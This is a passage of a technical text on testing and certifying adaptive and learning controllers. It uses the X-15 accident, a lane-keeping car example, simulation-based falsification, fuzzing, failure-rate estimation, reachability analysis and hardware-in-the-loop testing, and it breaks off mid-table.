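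The MH-96 adaptive controller, which was not a neural network, compared how fast the aircraft was turning with how fast the pilot wanted it to turn, and multiplied the difference by a gain. A second mechanism raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly at a known frequency, the first sign of instability, and lowered it when the trembling exceeded a set size. This kept the gain close to the highest stable value without measuring air density. A similar rule would hold bK near 0.618 for the car with d = 2. The gain would be about 0.62 at b = 1 and would drop to about 0.48 after the change of tyres, so the car would remain stable.

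The rule assumes that trembling reliably indicates too high a gain, but on the X-15 it gave both false positives and false negatives. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own movements resembled trembling and drove the gain down. On one flight, noise made the controller perform so badly that the pilot switched to manual thrusters.

The gain could also rise too far. The linkages had some play, so small commands did not move the tail and produced no trembling. NASA describes how the gain then drifted above the critical value until a larger movement took up the play and the pilot's controls shook. A large command from the pilot also made the gain rise when it should have fallen, because it pushed the electronics to their limit, where the signal no longer contained the trembling that the mechanism was designed to detect.

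What happens next can be worked out for the car. Suppose the gain has risen to K = 1 with d = 2, and no command can exceed 0.5. Small swings grow because K is above 0.618. Once they are large enough, the limit on the commands stops their growth, and the offsets repeat this pattern forever:

1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5

Engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. Classical describing-function analysis can predict its size. It treats the limited steering as a gain that falls as the swing grows, and finds the swing at which this gain equals the stability limit. For the car, the method gives 0.98 metres, and the true value is 1 metre. The steering is at its left or right limit for most of the cycle, so little of it is left for anything else.

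On the X-15, the same tail surfaces controlled pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so when controlling one used up their range of movement, they could no longer control the other. This happened briefly on two flights before the accident.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was piloting the adaptive X-15 on its 65th flight, for which engineers had fitted an experimental probe to the wingtip. NASA (2015) reports that the probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but that nobody had tested its commercially made motor for use in thin air, where its high voltage could jump across gaps. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) is the source for the times below.

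| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch from a carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, sparks in the probe's motor start to disturb the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that two of the stabilising functions have dropped out |
| 10:32:51 | The flight controller tells Adams that he has passed the highest point, which he puts at about 261,000 feet |
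| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller enters a limit cycle and drives the tail surfaces from stop to stop |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The controller was not solely to blame. According to Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, long before the limit cycle began. They also list a cockpit instrument that could show two different things in the same way, ground staff who kept reassuring the pilot despite signs of malfunction, and a very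 high workload. They believe that Adams forgot to switch off the adaptive controller when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

After the aircraft had come out of its spin, the controller removed the last chance of recovery. For 17 seconds the tail surfaces moved at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second but could not pull the aircraft out of its dive. Engineers had known that the controller tended to oscillate at high gain, but they had considered this harmless, and on most flights it was.

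Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case, and that describing-function analysis explained it. A simulated flight shows a limit cycle only if the tester chooses a command large enough to start one, whereas the analysis covers all sizes of swing at once.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used fault injection in an earlier reconstruction, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the aircraft with a model of the MH-96 and, 80 seconds into the flight, cut the effectiveness of one of the two tail surfaces by 80%. Before the fault, the simulated aircraft had usually kept within 1% of its maximum altitude and 3% of its speed. Afterwards, its heading drifted to about 15 degrees, as Adams's had, and it left its path near the highest point and fell in a rapid roll. With a newer adaptive controller, the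 simulated aircraft completed the same flight with the same fault.

The simulation shows that such a fault could have caused the loss of control. It is weaker evidence that the fault did cause it, because Dydek and colleagues chose the 80% to represent an electrical disturbance whose effect they had not measured, and because their simulated aircraft never came out of the spin. They also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. A simulation of one injected fault cannot establish that, especially for an accident in which the displays and the ground crew played such a large part.

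### Dynamics that the designer left out

After the X-15, control theorists developed adaptive rules with proofs of stability. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined how such rules behave when the real plant differs slightly from the model in the proof. Unmodelled dynamics are fast parts of the plant's response that the model omits, such as the lag of a motor or the bending of a structure. Their counterexample became a standard test for new adaptive controllers.

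Rohrs and colleagues analyse the error in the plant's output and the error in the controller's adjustable parameters. They show that the equations linking the two errors contain two operations with infinite gain, so there is no upper limit on how much these operations can amplify a signal. Arguments for robustness normally depend on such a limit. Without one, even a small omission in the model, combined with an unfavourable input or a disturbance the controller cannot measure, may make the system unstable.

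A simple rule for the lane-keeping car gives an idea of the problem, though it is not the system that Rohrs and colleagues studied. Let the car start with K = 0.2 and raise its gain whenever it is off centre:

K[k+1] = K[k] + 0.01·x[k]²

The delay is two steps, but the designer believes there is none and that the gain would therefore be safe up to 2. On the sloping road the offset settles near 0.1/K, so it never reaches zero and the gain keeps rising. The cube of K grows by about 0.0003 per step. During the first 700 steps the car gets steadily closer to the centre, from 0.5 metres away to less than 0.2. After about 760 steps the gain passes 0.618, and the car begins to swing. The swings make x² larger, which raises the gain even faster.

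A tester who watched the first 500 steps would see the car keep improving. Without the delay, the gain would take about 27,000 steps to reach its limit of 2, so the designer could also run a long simulation without seeing a problem.

The result caused a long argument among adaptive control researchers. When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published it in a journal, the editor mentioned years of discussion and added a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading control theorist. One later answer was to limit the adjustable parameters. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues do this with a projection, a rule that stops a parameter at a boundary when an update would carry it across. They prove that the method is robust to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose state the controller can measure. For the car, a cap of K = 0.5 would end the drift in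 time. But to choose the cap, the designer needs at least a rough idea of how much delay the model leaves out.

### Networks that keep learning

Adaptive rules like these adjust a few numbers, whereas a neural network that keeps learning in service adjusts all its weights. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) divides what can go wrong with such a network into three errors.

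The closed-loop identification error arises while engineers collect the training data. An unstable plant needs a working controller even during data collection, and that controller reacts to disturbances. On the sloping road, the car stays 0.2 metres off centre while its controller commands −0.1 at every step. A network trained on these records to model how commands move the car will predict that steering has no effect, because it has learned the combined effect of the steering and the slope.

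The action error appears when engineers freeze the trained network and put it in the loop. The network's mistakes take the plant to states that are rare in the training data, as with the imitation policies earlier. Lippi calculates the resulting shift for a plant that a conventional controller keeps stable. For the lane-keeping car, the formula divides the error in each step by 1 − (1 − bK), which equals bK. This accounts for the 2-millimetre offset in the earlier example of slightly wrong commands. Near the best operating point, the cost function grows with the square of the shift.

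The third, the tracking error, applies to a network that keeps learning. The best weights depend on the states the plant visits, and those states change as the network learns, so the best weights change too. Lippi defines the tracking error as the distance between the current and the best weights, but in the experiment measures how far the plant is from its desired path instead.

The experiment simulates a joint that becomes stiffer as it moves, called a Duffing oscillator:

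x[k+1] = 1.05·x[k] + 0.15·x[k]³ + u[k] + w[k]

Without control, the joint moves away from zero. A conventional controller first guided it through 150 steps of small movements, with a desired amplitude of 0.3. At x = 0.3 the cubic term contributes only 0.004 per step, so it had almost no effect on the data. A network with eight hidden units learned from these data and then assisted the conventional controller in much larger movements. In 100 runs with random disturbances, the system with the frozen network diverged 64 times. The table gives the average squared distance from the desired path in the other 36 runs.

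| Controller | Error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning, limited updates | 0.004 |
| With network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
| With network that learns fast, unlimited updates | 19.3 |

Continued learning clearly helped in these runs, but the comparison has two weaknesses. It covers only the 36 runs in which the frozen network stayed stable, and Lippi does not report how the learning network did in the other 64. More importantly, the task changed between training and use. The experimenter ordered the large movements, which would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states with any network, so the 64% does not measure how far the network's own actions took it there.

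A classical adaptive controller without a neural network also did well on the same oscillator, with an error of 0.006. A network trained with a method that removes the identification error still distorted the movement by 48% when frozen. This second result supports Lippi's point that collecting better training data does not replace adaptation, at least when the data leave out the conditions that matter.

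### Why a quiet plant teaches little

A component that learns in service needs informative data, and a well-controlled plant produces little of it. When the lane-keeping car starts 1 metre off centre, its first command moves it by half a metre. If the sensor is accurate to about 1 centimetre, this step is enough to estimate the actuator strength b to within a few per cent. The eighth command moves the car by 4 millimetres, which is less than the sensor error. From then on, the car could drive for a long time while the component learns almost nothing about the steering.

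Lippi calls this the identifiability trap. The X-15 had a version of it, since its gain drifted upwards when the aircraft was moving too little to show that the gain was too high. The usual remedy is persistent excitation, which means making small deliberate movements to keep the data informative. These movements make the ride less smooth and may be dangerous near an obstacle or at the edge of stability.

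A component that keeps learning can also forget. Lippi's network updates its weights after every step using only the latest measurement, so it fits the present movement closely and loses what it had learned about others. This does no harm when the movement repeats, but a car that adapts this way during an hour on a straight motorway may forget how to take a bend. Continuing to train the network on stored older examples reduces the risk.

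### Slow and bounded adaptation

Learning is also a feedback loop, with its own stability limit. Suppose the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, has curvature a around its lowest point. An update with learning rate γ multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − γa, so the learning converges only if γa is between 0 and 2. For the car without delay, bK must meet the same condition. For a network with many weights, Lippi proves the corresponding result using the largest curvature anywhere.

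The proof also requires the plant to settle much faster than the weights change. Otherwise the weights are updated as if the remaining effect of an old movement came from the latest weights. When there is no delay, the car's offset halves at each step and falls below 1% of its initial value after seven steps, so weights that take hundreds of steps to change noticeably would satisfy the requirement. Nobody can calculate the largest curvature of a real network during operation. Lippi instead limits the size of each update in the simulation and describes this as a heuristic.

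Limiting the learned component's output is more dependable than slowing its learning, because weights that change slowly can still move far over time, as the slowly rising gain on the sloping road showed. Suppose a fixed controller with K = 0.5 steers the car without delay, and the learned component may add at most 0.05 to any command in either direction. Whatever the network learns, the car then stays within 0.1 metres of where the fixed controller alone would have put it. Lippi's experiment also kept the conventional controller running but did not limit the network's contribution, and the system still diverged in most runs.

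A limit on the output can cause incorrect learning, as on the X-15, where a signal at its limit hid the signs of instability. The newer controller of Dydek and colleagues calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest.

NASA designed the controller for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, cautiously. The main controller has fixed gains, and a simple adaptive addition strengthens its response when the rocket strays too far from its path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion, over more than 100 trajectories that included extreme cases. The addition is meant to help with faults that engineers cannot anticipate when they set fixed gains. In launches between 1990 and 2002, more than 40% of the failures caused by other malfunctions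 might have been avoided with more advanced guidance and control.

Adaptation isn't always clearly worthwhile. Pilots rated the adaptive X-15 about the same as the two aircraft with conventional gains in most phases of flight. The adaptive system was better mainly in very thin air and during reentry.

### What a test of a changing component can certify

An ordinary test applies only to the weights the component had at the time. If those weights change in service, the result is weak evidence of how the component will behave later. The X-15 controller met all the performance requirements in its acceptance flights, yet on the aircraft's 65th flight it entered a limit cycle that prevented recovery from a dive.

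Engineers can instead test the whole range over which the component may change. Suppose the car's delay is two steps, its actuator strength stays between 0.8 and 1.5, and the adaptation may choose any gain from 0.2 to 0.4. The product bK then lies between 0.16 and 0.6, so the loop is stable at every permitted gain under every expected condition. Engineers must still limit how fast the gain changes, because a loop that is stable at each fixed gain can become unstable if the gain keeps changing quickly.

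This kind of certificate shows that every permitted gain is safe in every condition, so any fixed gain from the same range is safe too, and adaptation can only improve performance somewhat. Adaptation is essential when no single gain works well in all conditions. If b can vary from 0.1 to 2, a fixed gain of 0.3 is always stable, but at b = 0.1 the car needs more than 20 steps to halve its offset. A gain of 3 works well at b = 0.1 but is unstable at b = 2. Safety then depends on whether the gain adapts to the change in time, as it did for the X-15 each time it returned to dense air.

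In such cases engineers need to test the adaptation rule itself. The tests should include sudden changes in the plant, long quiet periods, commands at the actuator's limit, and noise that resembles the signal from which the component learns. They should also run long enough for slow drift to appear, and record the parameters as well as the plant's path, since the car with the rising gain looked better and better until it became unstable. Nobody can test every combination of weights in a network with millions of them, so engineers can realistically certify only a bound on the network's output, together with the controller that works within that bound. If a developer retrains the network and installs a new version, the new weights need their own tests. A car that adapts on the road changes without a pause for testing, so it needs limits that it cannot change and a stored set of tested weights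 to return to when it reaches those limits.

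## Searching for failures in simulation and estimating how rare they are

Nobody can list by hand every gust, starting position and sensor error that a car may encounter. A simulator can run thousands of combinations overnight, and a search program can use each result to choose the next run. A pass-or-fail result gives the program little information for that choice, so engineers first define a numerical score for how well a run meets the requirement.

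### From a requirement to a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The requirement that the lane-keeping car's offset always stays below 1 metre becomes

always (|x| < 1).

The robustness value of a run is then the smallest value that 1 − |x| takes during the run. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin in metres.

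Suppose the car has K = 0.5 and two steps of delay, and starts 0.8 metres left of the centre.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (m) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Margin to 1 m | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The smallest margin is 0.2, so the robustness value is 0.2. Any other run whose offsets differ from these by less than 0.2 metres at every step also satisfies the requirement.

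In STL, "always" takes the smallest margin and "eventually" the largest, while "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. The same run can satisfy one wording of a requirement and violate another. "Eventually within 0.1 metres of the centre" has the value 0.1 in this run, because the car crosses the centre at step 4, although it then swings 0.6 metres to the other side. Because of that swing, "always within 0.5 metres from step 5 onwards" has the value −0.1.

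Robustness values have some awkward properties. If a requirement combines an offset in metres with a speed in km/h, "and" compares 0.2 with 3 as if they had the same unit, so engineers have to scale each part first. The value also reflects only the worst moment, so a run with one close call can score the same as a run with fifty. (Monitors can evaluate the same formulas while a system operates.)

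### Searching for a failing run

Falsification is a search for inputs that make the whole system violate a requirement. It usually goes like this:

1. Describe the exogenous inputs by a few parameters, each with a permitted range.
2. Choose values for the parameters and simulate a run.
3. Compute the robustness value.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values.
5. Stop at a negative score, or when the time runs out.

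Suppose the car above starts at the centre, and a sidewind moves it by 0.1 metres per step. The wind blows left for P steps, then right for P steps, and keeps alternating for 40 steps in total. The only parameter is P, a whole number from 1 to 20.

| P | Largest offset | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 m | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.44 m | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.54 m | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.98 m | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.15 m | −0.15 |

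After a disturbance, this car swings back and forth about once every 11 steps. A wind that reverses every 5 steps repeats every 10, which is almost the same rhythm, so the swings build up. A steady wind of the same strength never moves the car more than 0.35 metres from the centre.

With pass/fail verdicts, the first four runs would look the same. The robustness values show that P = 6 is very close to failing, so nearby values are worth trying. But they can also mislead. The score rises slightly from P = 20 to P = 10, and a search that accepts only improvements might stop there.

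The choice of parameters can matter more than the search method. A random choice of P finds the failure once in 20 tries. If the tester instead draws a new gust between −0.1 and 0.1 metres at every step, the offset has a standard deviation of only 15 centimetres, and random runs will practically never reach 1 metre. A search may therefore find nothing because its parameters could not describe the dangerous inputs.

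### Ways of choosing the next input

| Search | How it chooses the next run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws values without regard to earlier scores | Rarely finds failures that need an unusual combination |
| Evolutionary | Keeps the inputs with the worst scores for the system, then alters and recombines them | Often needs thousands of runs |
| Bayesian | Fits a statistical model to the scores, then tries inputs where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain | Becomes difficult with many parameters |
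| Learned | Trains a network to predict scores, or to choose disturbances step by step | Needs training runs and can be wrong where data are scarce |

Random search remains a useful baseline because its simulations are independent and can run in parallel. Bayesian search suits slow simulators, where it is worth doing extra computation to choose each simulation.

Learned predictions can also replace some simulations. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) describes a rule for deciding when. Suppose the model predicts a score F with an error of at most e. If every value from F − e to F + e is positive, the test counts as a pass without being simulated. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the simulator runs the test. With e = 0.1 in the wind example, a prediction of 0.46 for P = 8 would let the tester skip the simulation,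 but a prediction of 0.02 for P = 6 would not. The rule depends on a reliable e, and there may be few examples near a rare failure for estimating it.

### Perception errors that matter in the loop

Rendering camera images for every run of a search is slow. A two-stage method reduces this work. It first tests the perception network on its own, using many images of different roads in different light, and collects the network's errors. It then uses closed-loop simulation only to test whether those errors lead to a violation.

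Suppose the car has no delay and drives on the sloping road (w = 0.1), where it settles 0.2 metres off centre. The first stage finds two errors. A shadow makes the network's reading 0.3 metres too low for one frame. Fresh asphalt without markings makes the network output 0 instead of 0.2 for ten frames, which is a smaller error in each frame.

In the loop, the shadow moves the car to 0.35 metres off centre and the car then returns, so the robustness value is 0.65. On the asphalt, the car does not steer while the slope pushes it 0.1 metres at every step, so it ends up 1.2 metres off centre, with a robustness value of −0.2. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw the same mismatch in their street tests.

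The first stage can miss errors that occur only in unusual states, because its pictures may not include those states. One way to choose better pictures is to simulate the loop twice beforehand, once with perfect perception and once with the worst readings the network could plausibly give. The search for bad pictures can then concentrate on situations where the two runs have different outcomes, since perception errors do not matter where both runs pass, and something other than perception is at fault where both fail.

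### Stress tests for a drone

Sometimes no requirement applies to a test run, as with the drone's irregular altitude profile described at the start. Testers can then look for conditions in which the designer's assumptions fail. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues did this for the assumption of linear behaviour in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), using simulations of the Crazyflie drone, an electric motor and a light aircraft. All three have conventional controllers with no learned components.

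A linear system responds to a sine-wave request with a sine wave of the same frequency, so other frequencies in the response indicate non-linear behaviour. The testers asked the drone to rise and fall between 0.1 and 2 times per second, by up to 6 metres. At each frequency tested, they used a binary search to find the amplitude at which the extra frequencies reached 15%. This took 112 simulated flights. Another 1,012 flights used square, sawtooth, triangular and trapezoidal waves up to those amplitudes, with more of them near the upper limit.

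The drone's behaviour stops being linear when its motors reach full power, and also when it has to descend quickly, because the propellers cannot push it downwards. Across tests of the three systems, the actuators spent between 0% and 95% of the time at their limits, so the method produced conditions ranging from easy to extreme.

These experiments also used metamorphic relations, statements about how the results of two related runs should differ. One was that a larger or faster request should produce more non-linearity. This relation did not always hold. Engineers can use such exceptions to decide where to look for effects that the design left out.

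The later work by Mandrioli and colleagues, which compared two versions of the drone's altitude control, uses three relations that hold for every linear system:

- If a request is the sum of two others, its path is the sum of their paths.
- If a request is α times as large, so is its path.
- If a request comes later, its path is the same but later.

The testers first request simple movements of 0.2 metres and record the paths the drone takes. They then add, scale and shift these requests to form a long, irregular one, and combine the recorded paths in the same way to get an expected path. The distance between the expected path and the actual path measures how far the drone's behaviour is from linear.

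An evolutionary search that simply maximised this distance would mostly find crashes, with the drone tens of metres from its path, and engineers learn little from those. The score for the Crazyflie was therefore

score = (distance from expected path) / e^(6.66 · (tracking error − 0.15)),

where the tracking error is the average distance between the requested and the actual path, in metres. An extra 15 centimetres of tracking error divides the score by about 2.7.

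Across 3,200 random combinations, the drone's average distance from its expected path was 0.06 metres. The evolutionary search raised that average to 0.14 metres in about 2,240 flights, with an average tracking error of 0.16. In one flight it found, the drone tilted to move sideways, lost lift and sank below its expected altitude for several seconds. None of the usual requirements would have applied to that flight.

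The figures reported by Mandrioli and colleagues do not support their claim that the new measure is uncorrelated with the tracking error in tests without gross failures. For the drone, the tracking error explained 48% of the variation in the new measure, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The rest of the variation may still be useful to engineers.

Learned controllers are rarely assumed to be linear, but other relations can still apply. If a tester mirrors the road and the starting position, the path should be mirrored too. The tester doesn't have to set a limit in metres, and the check works on any road. But it is easy to pass, since even a policy that always outputs 0, and so never steers, satisfies it.

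### Fuzzing small drones

Fuzzing tests a system by feeding it many random or slightly altered inputs. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes using a program called SaFUZZ to fuzz a search-and-rescue drone. The tests targeted the logic that switches between flight modes, a change that the mission software, the autopilot or a human pilot can request. This logic was not learned, but a drone steered by a learned policy would need similar logic.

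Each test combined a phase of the mission, an event such as the pilot taking over, a delay before the event, and sometimes GPS noise or a virtual boundary. SaFUZZ simulated 11,160 flights in 248 hours. Of these, 77 failed, and the program reduced them to 11 distinct cases. The drone's lead software architect then examined each case with the researchers:

- Seven were faults in how the drone changed modes.
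- One was a fault in the autopilot software.
- Three were false alarms, because the test's own rules did not reflect that the autopilot treats certain commands as the same mode.

The developers' usual testing had found only one of the seven in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation. The team also tried to reproduce six faults on a real drone, and four occurred there.

In one fault, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take over during takeoff. SaFUZZ repeated this case 20 times for each range of delays.

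| Delay before the pilot takes over | Runs in which the drone ignored the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The drone takes off in one mode, then switches to another in which the mission software steers it. The drone accepted the pilot's command only after that switch. A test that used only a 6-second delay would have passed every time.

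### When repeated runs disagree

A simulator may give different results when it runs the same test again. Engineers call such tests flaky. Small rounding differences, the order in which a computer runs parallel tasks, and variation in a network's computing time can all change the simulated path. A study by Amini and colleagues found that rerunning tests of driving systems could change both their scores and the number of failures detected. A search for failures may therefore discard a dangerous input because the system happened to pass once.

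Flakiness also makes failures harder to explain. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by repeatedly removing parts and checking whether the rest still fails, normally with one run per check. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) adapt it to simulators whose results vary. They test it on an elevator controller and a Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot steered by a neural network in the Gazebo simulator.

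In one worked example, a rover passes 20 waypoints and leaves its track at the 17th. The program removes everything after the failure and restarts the rover from waypoint 9, where it still fails. The rover also fails from waypoint 13 but not from 15, and in a final attempt it fails from 14. Engineers then have to study four waypoints instead of 17.

The program runs each shortened test 30 times by default. It groups the failures by type so that it follows the same failure throughout. It uses Fisher's exact test to compare how often the shortened and original tests fail, and the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the characteristics of the failures. A faster version runs the shortened test once and repeats it only if the original failure does not appear.

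Valle and colleagues report that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which they attribute to removing segments that added random variation. That is plausible, but the procedure itself makes this result more likely because it rejects shortened tests that fail clearly less often. It also treats two sets of failures as alike when the Mann–Whitney test finds no significant difference, although with few failures that test may miss a real difference.

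Restarting mid-run can also change the problem. The waypoints in the example record the rover's position and orientation but not its speed. For the lane-keeping car with two steps of delay, restarting from the offset alone would remove the two commands already under way, which carry the car past the centre.

### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

One of the five runs in the wind example failed, but 20% is not an estimate of how often the car fails on the road, because the search picked P = 5 to find failures. The rate on the road depends on how often the wind reverses at that rhythm, which the search does not measure.

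The same applies to the 77 failures in 11,160 drone flights. In the takeover case, the failure rate depends on when pilots actually intervene. If 10% of interventions during takeoff come within the first second and 20% come between 1 and 5 seconds, the drone ignores 0.1 × 100% + 0.2 × 65% = 23% of them. If the shares are instead 1% and 4%, it ignores 3.6%.

To estimate a failure rate, testers need runs whose inputs occur as often as they would in service. If the failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so if n runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For example, 300 runs without a failure bound the rate at about 1%. For the drone, 20 runs without a failure at delays of 5 to 10 seconds still allow a failure rate of up to about 14% for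 such delays.

The bound requires independent runs. If 300 runs use only ten different weather conditions, and failures depend mainly on the weather, the evidence is closer to that of ten runs. The bound also fails if engineers repair the system and repeat the same runs until all of them pass, because they have then fitted the system to the test.

Bounding a very low failure rate takes many simulation runs. For a bound of one in a million, it takes three million runs without a failure. SaFUZZ needed about 80 seconds per flight, and at that pace three million flights would take more than seven years.

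### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the calculation. Let z stand for the exogenous inputs of a run, f(z) for their probability in service and g(z) for their probability in the simulation. I(z) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from n runs is

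p ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(zᵢ) · f(zᵢ)/g(zᵢ).

Each failure thus counts for less if the simulation made its inputs more frequent.

Suppose a severe gust occurs on one drive in 1,000, and the car leaves its lane on 20% of drives with such a gust and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.0002, so 1,000 ordinary runs would most likely show no failure. If the tester instead includes the gust in half of the 1,000 runs, about 100 runs fail. Each failure has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002.

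Falsification can help choose g, because the failures it finds show which conditions to sample more often. But g must also cover failures that nobody has found yet. Suppose the car also fails on one calm drive in 1,000. If the tester includes a gust in every run, the estimate is still 0.0002, although the true rate is now 0.0012.

The result also depends on f, which usually comes from limited records of ordinary operation. Suppose the strength of a gust follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, and a gust of more than 1 metre to the left pushes the car out of its lane. The car then leaves its lane about once in 32,000 drives. If the standard deviation is really 0.3 metres, it does so about once in 2,300. A 20% increase in the standard deviation raises the failure rate by a factor of nearly 14, and more simulated runs using the wrong value would not reveal the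 mistake.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the reachable sets introduced earlier, which cover all runs of a model at once. Engineers must supply equations for the plant, the complete controller including any network weights, a set of starting states, and limits on every exogenous input, but they do not need probabilities.

For the lane-keeping car with K = 0.5 and two steps of delay, the largest possible offset is quick to calculate because the equations are linear. A single push of 1 metre leads to later offsets of 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.75 and so on. The worst wind always blows in the direction that makes these effects add up, so the largest possible offset is the sum of their sizes, about 13, times the strongest push. With pushes of up to 0.1 metres, the car can reach 1.3 metres from the centre, somewhat more than the 1.15 that the search found. With pushes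 of up to 0.07 metres, it can never get further than 0.91 metres from the centre. Simulated runs could not establish this, because they cannot cover every possible wind pattern within the limit.

Non-linear models usually require approximations. The calculated set must contain every state that the model can reach, so it is often too large, and the excess can grow with each step. Suppose the car has no delay and starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the centre. A simple program might calculate x − 0.5x as if the two occurrences of x were unrelated numbers, and get a range of 0.35 to 0.65 metres after one step, although the true range is 0.45 to 0.55. The width of the calculated range grows by half at every step, so the program would eventually report that a stable car might leave its lane. Better methods keep track of how the quantities depend on each other, but they need more computing time.

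Engineers can therefore analyse linear plants with thousands of state variables or more, but typical examples with a neural network in the loop have about a dozen or fewer, and the network is tiny compared with a VLA. Even for the small racing car of Geng and colleagues, each calculation took more than a week.

A camera adds a further difficulty because even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input values, and nobody has an equation for every picture that a road can produce in all kinds of light and weather. Engineers therefore usually replace the camera and perception network with the true offset plus a bounded error, as in the earlier calculation. The result is only as reliable as the recordings used to set that bound.

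The plant's equations can also be wrong. The limit of 0.91 metres holds for b = 1. With the new tyres from the earlier example (b = 1.3), the car is unstable, and the calculation shows this only if the engineers included that value of b from the start.

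## From the simulator to real hardware

Searches, failure estimates and reachable sets all rely on a model of the plant. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding physical run. Engineers can narrow it by replacing simulated parts of the loop with real ones, but each replacement tends to make tests slower, more expensive or more dangerous.

### Which parts are real

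The table applies the usual names to the lane-keeping car, with a trained network as its policy.

| Set-up | Real parts | Faults it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | None. The network runs in its training software | Badly trained policy, gain too high |
| Software-in-the-loop | The product's code, on an ordinary computer or an emulator | Programming errors, confused units |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The code, on the type of processor that the product uses | Rounding differences, compiler errors, slow computations |
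| Hardware-in-the-loop | The car's control computer and its electrical connections | Faults in drivers and connectors, badly timed signals |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, in an empty area, with simulated sensor data | Weak or uneven steering, slow brakes |
| Mixed reality | The car and its sensors, with some virtual objects | Perception errors from real light, lenses and noise |
| Test track | Everything, with dummies or hired drivers as other road users | Faults of the complete car in arranged situations |
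| Public road | Everything | Failures in situations that nobody arranged |

These names are imprecise. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a test by stating which of six components are real: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the control computer with its software. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator may send electrical signals to the computer's input pins or write numbers directly into its memory. Writing to memory skips the code that reads the sensors, so a fault in that code would not affect the test. PIL often means processor-in-the-loop, but Mandrioli uses it for process-in-the-loop, in which the real plant runs.

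Software engineers commonly rank the set-ups. Valle and colleagues, for example, describe model-, software- and hardware-in-the-loop testing as levels of increasing fidelity. However, a higher level may not reveal every fault that the simpler ones reveal.

### Ten faults in a drone

Mandrioli and two co-authors tested this assumption on the Crazyflie drone. In software-in-the-loop tests, they ran the drone's compiled code on an emulator, a program that imitates the drone's processor. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, they ran the code on the drone's own computer and paused it every millisecond to read the motor commands, advance the simulated physics and write new sensor readings into memory. They also flew the real drone.

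The team put ten faults into the software, one at a time, and had the drone take off and make two small sideways moves. Two faults came from the manufacturer's records, and they modelled the others on surveys of common faults in robots. The table shows whether each fault disturbed the flight.

| Fault | Emulator | Drone's computer | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding sets every motor command to zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
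| Estimated starting position is 1.5 m off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed estimate uses inconsistent gyroscope data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two programs assume different units for a motor command | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accelerometer bytes in the wrong order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two gyroscope axes swapped | Yes | No | Yes |
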